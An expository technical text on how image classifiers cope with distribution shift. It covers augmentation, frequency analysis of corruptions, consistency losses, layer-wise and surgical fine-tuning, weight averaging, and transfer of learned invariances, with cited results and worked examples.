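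Training on the same distortions used in testing helped greatly, as it does for rotation. A large vision transformer pretrained on LAION averaged about 57% accuracy on the six distortions, and about 88% after fine-tuning on ImageNet images with those distortions. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

Yet the best models did well without this fine-tuning. They were far more accurate than the best of 19 people in a laboratory test on the stickers, the geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and about as accurate on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues think the models had probably not been trained on any of these distortions. If so, large-scale pretraining provides some robustness that similarity to particular training images does not explain.

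## What else decides which corruptions benefit?

Similarity between augmentations and corruptions explains much of where augmentation helps, but it gives little reason to expect harm. Mintun and colleagues found that adding operations unlike a given corruption usually hurts performance on it very little. But training on images with added random noise can make a network much worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traces this to spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness changes across an image.

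### Coarse structure and fine detail

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and capture broad patterns, such as a bright sky above a dark field. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and capture fine detail, such as the texture of fur. For example, take two neighbouring pixels with brightness 100 and 60. Their low-frequency part is the average, 80, and their high-frequency part is the 20 by which each pixel differs from it. Mist that adds 30 to both pixels changes only the low-frequency part, while noise that happens to add 10 to the first pixel and subtract 10 from the second changes only the high-frequency part.

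Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same average strength at all frequencies. Photographs are much stronger at low frequencies, so noise mainly obscures their fine detail. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel part of the way towards the average brightness. The change is a faint negative of the picture, so it is mostly low-frequency, like the picture. Fog is also mostly low-frequency.

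Yin and colleagues hypothesise that training on noisy copies of images makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure. The network should then do better on corruptions that disturb fine detail and worse on those that disturb coarse structure. The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent. All the networks also trained on flipped and cropped images, and the version of AutoAugment here omits the brightness and contrast operations.

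| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised accuracy by about 25 points on shot noise and lowered it by about 25 on contrast. The overall benefit depends on how one averages the results. Mean accuracy rose by more than 5 points, but the mean corruption error, which Yin and colleagues calculate relative to the standard network instead of AlexNet, fell only from 100 to 98. The error on fog rose from 10% to 28%, which counts as a near tripling because the metric divides by the standard network's error.

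Better evidence for the frequency explanation comes from networks that never trained on noise. Yin and colleagues filtered an ImageNet network's input images in both training and testing. Removing fine detail lowered accuracy on fog from 57% to 40% and raised it on glass blur from 42% to 60%. Removing coarse structure instead raised accuracy on fog to 65% and lowered it on glass blur to 35%. They also added waves of fixed strength to test images, one frequency at a time. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, while the noise-trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest.

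*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength generalises well to the blur, weather and digital corruptions in ImageNet-C. This may be compatible with Yin and colleagues' findings, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on fog and contrast falls. In their ImageNet results, average accuracy on the nine corruptions other than noise rose by about 0.3 points, with a gain of 10 points on glass blur and losses of 9 to 10 on fog and contrast. The strength of the noise probably matters too.

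The frequency account fails a more direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped against fog if that mix were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy on fog fell from 74% to 46% at the highest severity and from 90% to 75% on average, even though the network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse structure, which carries most of a natural image. Another reason may be that two changes with the same frequency spectrum can look quite different, because the spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up.

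For geometric augmentation, the account fits the earlier finding that overlaid copies help against blur. Shifting an image moves its waves without changing their strength, so a shifted copy gives the network no reason to rely less on fine detail. Overlaying copies does. If a program averages an image with copies shifted one pixel to the left and one to the right, it multiplies a horizontal wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by

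$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi f)}{3}$$

Averaging the copies preserves 97% of the strength of a wave 20 pixels long but removes a wave three pixels long. The averaged image therefore lacks fine detail, like a blurred photograph.

However, losing fine detail in training need not make a network less robust to coarse changes. When Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the single-wave test on a network trained with AugMix, it was much more robust than a standard network at middle and high frequencies and just as robust at low ones. AutoAugment also avoided most of the trade-off in the table above and did worse than standard training only on pixelation. Both methods use a variety of operations, and AugMix also keeps part of the original image in every copy. According to *Suppress and Diversify*, later methods have extended this mixing to image styles and frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in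 *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, find that a network's architecture and the dataset also affect which frequencies it is sensitive to.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Training on one corruption can fail to help against another, even when the two occupy much the same frequencies and look alike to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks on different distortions, using ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair. They compared the networks with people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Each network beat the people on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others.

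Surprisingly, a network trained on one kind of noise can fail on another. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either was close to guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out one of these two kinds of noise. The networks did well on everything they had trained on, but got only 11 to 14% of images with the left-out noise right. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

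Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10-C and got a much more encouraging result. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out.

| Missing corruption | Standard training, % | Trained on the other 12, % |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
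| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 corruptions. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from similar corruptions in the training set. When shot noise was left out, for example, the network still trained on speckle noise, and there were several kinds of blur. Yin and colleagues also used the same severity in training and testing. But salt-and-pepper noise looks similar to uniform noise, and training on it didn't help Geirhos and colleagues' networks with uniform noise at all. This is a reason to measure similarity in a network's features, as Mintun and colleagues did, instead of judging it by eye.

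Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *VITA*, found the same narrowness in CIFAR-10 networks trained on a single corruption at its mildest level. These networks did extremely well on some corruptions, usually ones similar to the training corruption, and very poorly on others. For this experiment, the researchers deliberately left out a loss term they otherwise used to keep predictions stable, which may affect how far the gains spread.

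### Penalising inconsistent predictions

The term is AugMix's consistency loss. By default, AugMix draws its overlay weights so that every set adding up to 1 is equally likely, and blending in the original image limits the damage that a long chain of operations can do to a picture. In the full method, the program makes two overlaid copies of each image and computes class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the copies. The loss is

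$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0 + p_1 + p_2}{3}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the original image. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average $M$.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and gives the two copies 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7, the three divergences from it are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.19, and the penalty is their mean, 0.11. The penalty would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.7, but also if all three were 0.1, because it doesn't depend on the label. Only the first term trains the network to answer correctly, and the second trains it to give the same answer for the copies.

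Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the consistency loss without overlaying. The table shows the average error (%) for this case and for the CIFAR-10-C cases given earlier, along with the same tests on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes. Standard training gives an average error of 53.3% on CIFAR-100-C.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
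| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Overlaid operations | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Overlaid operations and consistency loss | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The consistency loss helped in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Overlaying helped more, by 3.5 to 4.9 points. Each refinement helped about as much with the other as without it, so they don't seem to replace each other. The consistency loss needs two transformed copies of each image at every step, so some of its benefit may come from showing the network more copies rather than from the penalty. A fair comparison would use the same number of copies for the networks trained with and without the loss.

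### A control with equal numbers of copies

*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* provides such a control for 3D point clouds. It compares three ways of training each of ten network architectures. The first is standard training. The second adds a loss that penalises differences between the network's internal representations of an object and of three altered views of it: one rotated at random, one with noisy point positions, and one without the points hidden from a randomly placed camera. The third, the control, uses ordinary augmentation with the same kinds of view, in matching numbers and proportions, but without the extra loss. The test was ModelNet40-C, which applies 15 corruptions to 3D object models.

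Average accuracy on corrupted objects across the ten architectures was 0.721 with either standard training or augmentation alone, and 0.740 with the invariance loss. The table breaks the results down by corruption, showing the standard accuracy in per cent and the change from it in percentage points.

| Corruption | Standard | Augmentation alone | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (missing surfaces) | 36.4 | +17.0 | +13.4 |
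| Occlusion (missing surfaces) | 43.4 | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Added background points | 29.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Rotation | 82.0 | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Shear | 79.4 | −5.6 | −1.1 |

The large gains on missing surfaces came from the altered views, since the gains were at least as large without the loss. The loss limited the damage elsewhere. Augmentation alone also reduced accuracy on rotated objects, although rotation was one of the training transformations. Standard training already included moderate rotations, so the extra views may mostly have added extreme ones that did not help on the test.

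The results also suggest that gains depend on room for improvement as well as similarity to a training view. Networks gained little on Gaussian noise, which they had trained on but already handled well. They gained nothing on added background points, which they handled badly but which resembled no training view. Gains were large only where a corruption resembled a training view and the standard network was failing. The moderate gain on impulse noise fits this pattern less well, unless impulse noise counts as similar to Gaussian noise.

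The difference between 0.721 and 0.740 is less certain than the breakdown. The loss did better on seven architectures and worse on three, by up to 5.5 points, and each version was trained only once. The ten differences average 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. One architecture, RISurConv, also failed to train properly on the altered views, with or without the loss. Excluding RISurConv, the averages would be 0.724 for standard training, 0.742 for augmentation alone and 0.754 for the loss. So augmentation alone did help the typical architecture, and it left the overall average unchanged only because RISurConv failed.

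Point clouds are also very different from photographs. They have no pixels, texture or colour, and ImageNet-C has no close counterpart to removing hidden points. The invariance loss compares internal representations of separate views, while AugMix compares predicted probabilities for overlaid copies. The control shows that a consistency loss can work by protecting accuracy on corruptions the augmentation doesn't target, but it can't show that AugMix's loss works this way. The AugMix ablation can't settle the question either, because it reports only averages over all corruptions.

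*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also supports this with a comparison on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. A learned model produced recoloured copies of the digits. Training on these copies as ordinary augmentation clearly improved on the baselines, but accuracy was more than 20 points lower than when the same model was used to enforce invariance as a constraint. The task is artificial and designed to penalise any reliance on colour, so the gap would probably be much smaller with ordinary photographs.

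### Overlap between training and test

All these explanations are harder to test if the training images already contain the test corruption. To avoid this, researchers usually remove augmentations that share a name or an obvious effect with a benchmark corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for AugMix but kept autocontrast and equalize, which also alter contrast. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced error most on the contrast corruption, from 79% to 58% of AlexNet's error. Contrast is therefore hard to call an unmatched shift without qualification.

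*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* offers a more informative comparison, between versions of a classifier trained with and without the overlapping operations. The classifier inspects photographs of products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Each test image is randomly left unchanged or given one of six changes: darkening by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrinking by 5, 10 or 15% as if the camera had moved back. The score is AUROC, the probability (here in per cent) that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

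| Training augmentations | Unchanged images | Mixed test | Images shrunk by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.9 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Without shrinking or changes of light | 93.2 | 92.5 | 91.0 |

The overlapping augmentations raised the classifier's score by 1.7 points on unchanged images and 1.6 on the mixed test. The loss from unchanged to mixed images was almost the same with them (0.8 points) as without them (0.7), so training on the test changes can't explain most of this classifier's robustness. For scale, CSAD, a leading method that compares each product with images of good ones, fell from 97.7 to 68.1 on the same test.

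The source of the robustness is still uncertain. The second version kept flips, quarter turns and compression as well as blur and noise. It also started from DINOv3, whose pretraining photographs surely included dark pictures and distant objects, and removing the overlapping operations from the final training does not undo that exposure. Both test changes are simulations, and a real photograph in poor light would also have sensor noise and uneven illumination.

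## Which parts of a trained network need retraining?

Suppose the shelter's classifier works on upright photographs but fails on tilted ones. Continuing to train the old network on rotated copies may be quicker than training a new one, because the old one already has filters that respond to ears and fur. The developer then has to choose whether to update every layer, a few layers or only the last.

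### Rotation, one layer at a time

Quiroga and colleagues made copies of their two small convolutional networks that had been trained only on upright images, then retrained different layers of each copy on rotated images, freezing the rest. Retraining any layer could recover some accuracy, and retraining layers near the output helped much more than retraining layers near the input. However, retraining the final layer alone did worse than retraining the layers just before it. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was lower.

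Their explanation is that the early layers, although trained only on upright images, still pass on enough information to recognise a rotated object, and a retrained late layer can use it. The final layer, however, receives only what the layer before it has kept, and that layer was trained to summarise upright images. In the network with fully connected layers, the summary has probably lost some of what distinguishes a rotated 4 from a rotated 7. In the all-convolutional network, the final layer only forms weighted sums of the feature maps at each position, which is probably too simple to recover the invariance.

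A layer's size may matter as much as its position. In the all-convolutional network for MNIST, the final layer has 320 weights, while the last layer with 3 by 3 filters has 9,216, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being last from the effect of being small.

Work on larger networks supports the idea that final layers discard useful information. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of a frozen vision transformer. The more the new images differed from the pretraining images, the worse the final layers did compared with intermediate ones. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the final layer of another transformer worked well for flowers and ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but intermediate layers became more useful for images with altered contrast or speckle noise. After full fine-tuning, accuracy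 rose steadily towards the final layers, so the upper layers could learn to use the information when their weights were updated.

### A different layer for each shift

For other shifts, retraining the first layer can work best. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned trained networks one block of layers at a time on a small labelled set from a shifted distribution, such as 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They then tested the networks on new images with the same shift. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

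| Shift | No retraining | All layers | Best single block | Position of that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| New kinds of object within each class (Entity-30) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last |
| Labels renumbered (CIFAR-Flip) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last |

Retraining one well-chosen block beat retraining the whole network in each case, and two natural shifts gave similar results. On tissue slides from another hospital, where lighting differs, retraining only the layer that takes the pixels as input gave 95.6% accuracy, against 92.3% for retraining all layers. On satellite images from other regions, where buildings have different shapes and spacing, retraining the last three blocks did best (44.9%, against 38.9% for all layers).

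A short calculation shows why the first layer suits corruptions. Take a network with two layers, $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the shift multiplies every image by an invertible matrix $A$, as some kinds of blur do. Replacing $B$ by $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly:

$$v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}\,Ax) = v^\top\phi(Bx)$$

Retraining only the last layer may not correct for a shift that changes the images, because the frozen first layer can miss directions that matter in the changed images. If the shift instead multiplies every correct output by a constant, retraining the last layer can correct for it, but retraining only the first layer may not.

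Two features of the rotation experiment probably explain why its results were different, although Lee and colleagues did not test rotation. Rotation by one known angle is nearly invertible, but Quiroga and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle, and no single matrix undoes every angle. Their first layer also had 3 by 3 filters, which can sharpen a blurred edge but can't move an ear from the side of the picture back to the top. Later layers combine information from larger areas.

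The choice of layers also depends on the amount of data. Lee and colleagues found that the advantage of fine-tuning only the first block over fine-tuning every layer on CIFAR-10-C shrank as they added corrupted training images. They explain that with few examples, changing every layer causes overfitting and erases useful earlier learning. A developer who wants a classifier to handle rotated images can use software to rotate every labelled image in the original training set, so retraining all the layers is less risky for rotation than for a new hospital's slides.

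Finding the best block by trial requires one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tried an automatic rule that gives a larger learning rate to weights whose gradient is large relative to their size. This rule needs only one run, and it did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven tasks where they compared the two. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 81.4% accuracy, which is between the results for full fine-tuning and for tuning the best block.

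### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Surgical fine-tuning requires labelled images from the shifted distribution. Developers often have none, so they fine-tune a pretrained network on familiar images and hope it will also handle shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues show that updating every layer can then do worse on shifted images than training only the head.

Their argument uses a linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, and squared error. For one training image with error $r = v^\top Bx - y$, the gradients are

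$$\frac{\partial r^2}{\partial v} = 2r\,Bx, \qquad \frac{\partial r^2}{\partial B} = 2r\,v\,x^\top$$

The update to $B$ contains $x^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training image, then $x^\top u = 0$ and $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training images cover.

In a small example, two numbers describe each photograph, $x_1$ for the ears and $x_2$ for the muzzle in profile, and the correct score is $4x_1 + 4x_2$. All the training photographs show the animal from the front, so $x_2 = 0$. Pretraining has supplied the feature $x_1 + x_2$, or $B_0 = (1, 1)$, which is the correct score divided by 4. The head starts at $v = 1$.

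- Linear probing changes only $v$. It fits the training photographs with $v = 4$ and gives the score $4x_1 + 4x_2$, which is also correct for animals in profile.
- Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$. They start equal and receive equal updates, so both stop at 2, where their product is 4. The second entry of $B$ stays at 1. The score is $2(2x_1 + x_2) = 4x_1 + 2x_2$, which gives the muzzle half the weight it should have.

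Both methods fit the training photographs perfectly. For a photograph with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the correct score is 8, but full fine-tuning gives 6. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises only from 1 to 2 and never gets near 4.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. At every moment of full fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

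Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted images vary in the direction where they vary least, and $k$ is the number of features. The cosine compares the directions that the pretrained features use ($R_0$) with those missing from training ($S^\perp$). It is zero if some feature depends only on directions that training covers. The correct weights are $w_\star$, the distance from the starting head to the correct one is $\varphi$, and $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features.

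The proof relies on the coupling between the head and the features. The features are effectively frozen in the missing directions, so the model can predict well there only if the head comes close to its correct value. A random head starts far from that value, and moving it that far forces a large change in the features along the training directions, which makes predictions there wrong. The bound is uninformative when $\epsilon$ is large, which fits the intuition that poor features are worth changing.

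A possible remedy is to start with a better head by training the head alone first, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, probing sets $v = 4$, which brings the training error to zero and leaves nothing for full fine-tuning to change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but the result is limited because probing alone would then be enough. With imperfect features, full fine-tuning can improve the fit to familiar images, and a good starting head will hopefully keep the changes small.

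### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on deep networks, fine-tuning on familiar images only. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, average of 6 datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
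| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Trained on North American satellite images, tested on African and European ones | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close replica (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning did better than probing on familiar images and worse on shifted ones. Without the sketch dataset, probing's advantage on shifted images falls from 7 points to 5. Full fine-tuning also did worse than probing on familiar sketches, so that dataset doesn't show a trade-off between familiar and shifted accuracy.

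In practice, probing's advantage depended on the conditions in the theory. Full fine-tuning was almost 10 points more accurate than probing when the shift was tiny, as with CIFAR-10.1. It was also more accurate on shifted animal photographs (71% against 66%) when the researchers started from a weaker pretrained network. With early stopping, full fine-tuning was still less accurate than probing on average (61.3% against 67.1%), even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point.

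Direct evidence for distortion is more mixed. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The first figure is larger, as predicted, but the difference is small, and the theory depends on some features not moving at all. Probing before fine-tuning cut both movements to about a twentieth of their size, which is stronger support for the remedy.

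A later study found the opposite ranking. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on one of six image styles, such as clip art or quick drawings, and tested it on the others. The images came from DomainNet, the same collection as the sketches in the table above. Of the seven methods tested, linear probing had the lowest accuracy on the other styles (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). The other five methods, which update or add a small share of the weights, differed little from one another.

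Feature quality may explain why the two results differ. Li and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled set of 14 million images. If its frozen features suit drawings poorly, full fine-tuning could perform better under Kumar and colleagues' theory. But this is a guess, and the theory is hard to apply in practice because a developer can't easily tell in advance whether the pretrained features are good enough to freeze.

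### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy leaves fine-tuning alone and repairs the network afterwards. CLIP can classify photographs before any fine-tuning, by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune CLIP from its zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ to new weights $\theta_1$, and then use the average

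$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The five natural shifts include sketches and unusual scenes.

| Version | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
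|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the head fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The average outperformed both of the models it combined on both familiar and shifted images. Using the test results to choose the best $\alpha$ would have added only half a point on the shifted images.

When only the head changes, it is fairly clear why averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models helps. Scores are linear in the head's weights, so averaging two heads also averages their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model usually had the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model usually had the larger gap on ImageNet. The averaged answer tends to match that of the model with the larger gap, and that model was usually more accurate on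 that kind of image.

No such argument covers a full network, because its output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts gives a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging apparently works here because $\theta_1$ was trained starting from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Why it stays high is an open question. The method also needs an original network that can already do the task, and the shelter's network can't do it with a new random head.

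Wortsman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore not show which rate works better under shift.

### Tests on newer models

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested these remedies more stringently in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight variants of ImageNet, such as drawings or corrupted images, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. The table gives the average change in points for one size of vision transformer, by pretraining data.

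| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B (2 billion web images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |

Both remedies helped the models with smaller pretraining sets. For the LAION model, probing first made almost no difference, and averaging recovered less than half of the loss. One likely reason is that all these models already had a head trained on ImageNet, whereas probing first is meant to fix a random head. Something other than the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory must therefore have caused most of the collapse.

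Much of the loss from full fine-tuning came from the training settings. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. It therefore makes sense to try a lower learning rate before adopting any special method. Linear probing was the safest choice for this model, but it tends to learn the new task less well.

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a 2025 model trained on images and captions, starting from its zero-shot classifier. Full fine-tuning lowered its score by 25.7 points, and weight averaging reduced the drop to 7.3. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training reduced it to 3.1.

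Recent papers still use weight averaging as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a mid-sized CLIP model with weight averaging scored 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% over four shifts, and the paper's own method did somewhat better. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of its method that updates only one layer is competitive on ImageNet with full fine-tuning, probing before fine-tuning, and weight averaging. It also reports that longer training made several existing methods worse, even on familiar images.

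Another option is to retrain only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers and have few weights. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) finds that its success depends on how well the new training images represent the images the model will be used on. The paper proposes alternating between training these layers and training the head.

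### Augmentation during fine-tuning

Augmentation changes which directions the training images cover. In the example with ears and muzzles, adding some profile photographs would let full fine-tuning learn the correct weight for the muzzle. Rotated copies should likewise protect a network's features for rotated images. By the same reasoning, they would not protect features in directions that neither the originals nor the copies cover, so full fine-tuning on rotated images could still damage features needed for an unmatched shift. Quiroga and colleagues' retraining experiments didn't test this, because rotation was the only shift they included.

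The few experiments that vary augmentation suggest that augmentation doesn't remove the problem. Wortsman and colleagues repeated their comparison of fine-tuning settings, this time with stronger augmentation, and found similar trends, so weight averaging remained useful.

An extra loss term can also protect what the pretrained model already does well. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 20,000 ImageNet images and copies altered, by default, with JPEG compression. The features of altered and unaltered images moved closer together, and zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Without the extra term, the features still became more stable, but accuracy fell.

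Connect Later probes first, then fine-tunes with augmentations chosen to imitate the expected shift. According to *D-GAP* (2025), it is more accurate under shift than standard fine-tuning with generic augmentations, which often match the actual shift poorly. However, someone has to study each new shift and design the augmentations by hand.

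## Do invariances learned in pretraining survive transfer to a new task?

Developers can also use rotated copies earlier, while pretraining the network on other images. If a network pretrained on tilted cars and chairs has features that barely change when a cat tilts, the shelter can freeze those features, train a new head and collect only a few tilted photographs of its own. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) tested whether invariance learned on one set of objects holds for another, using images in which they controlled how the objects differed.

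### Objects pasted onto backgrounds

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this question. CIFAR-10's labels, for example, identify a cat but not its position or pose. Speicher and colleagues therefore generated a family of datasets called Transforms-2D. Their program takes one of 61 cut-out photographs of objects, such as a banana or a sock, transforms it, and pastes it onto one of 867 nature scenes. Each cut-out is a separate class, so all the variation within a class comes from the transformations and backgrounds. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, like CIFAR's.

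| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Geometric | translation, rotation by any angle, scaling, shear, vertical flip, horizontal flip |
| Photometric | hue, brightness, greyscale, posterizing, inversion, sharpening |
| Corruption | blur, noise, pixelation, elastic distortion, erasing a square, contrast |

To measure invariance, they compare the features $g(x)$ in a network's last hidden layer. For a set of transformations $T$ and a set of objects $O$, the sensitivity is

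$$\mathrm{sens}(g\mid T,O) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\bigl[\|g(x_1)-g(x_2)\|_2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\bigl[\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\bigr]}$$

In the numerator, $x_1$ and $x_2$ show the same object on the same background under two random transformations from $T$. In the denominator, $x$ and $x'$ are any two images from the dataset. A sensitivity of 0 means perfect invariance, and a sensitivity near 1 means transforming an object changes the features as much as replacing the whole image. If the features of two versions of the same sock are 3 units apart on average and those of two random images are 20 apart, the sensitivity is 0.15. Without the denominator, a network could seem invariant because all its feature values are small.

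### Matching transformations against more data

For the target task, Speicher and colleagues drew 30 objects and three types of transformation, such as rotation, blur and posterizing. They drew 30 other objects and pretrained two networks on them, one with the target's three types of transformation and the other with three different types, such as translation, scaling and inversion. They then froze both networks and trained a new final layer for each on the target task. Only the pretraining transformations differ between the networks, so these must account for any systematic difference in accuracy. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with new random draws.

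To see how much this matters compared with other choices, they trained such pairs under a range of conditions:

- between 1,000 and 500,000 pretraining images;
- five architectures, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer;
- four sets of pretraining classes, from none of the target's classes to all of them plus as many others.

Both networks in a pair did about equally well on the pretraining task, so their accuracy there did not predict how they would differ on the target task. The matched network did much better on the target task in every case. With the synthetic images, even the worst matched network beat the best mismatched one. Matching the transformations made a larger difference than the number of images or the architecture. Only the choice of classes had a comparable effect, and only for the mismatched networks.

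The advantage was smaller on real photographs. Speicher and colleagues pretrained networks on half the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and transferred them to the other half, augmenting the images with the same transformations as before. Matching the pretraining transformations to those of the target task usually raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Changing the architecture or the choice of classes had a similar effect, and changing the number of images had a similar or larger one.

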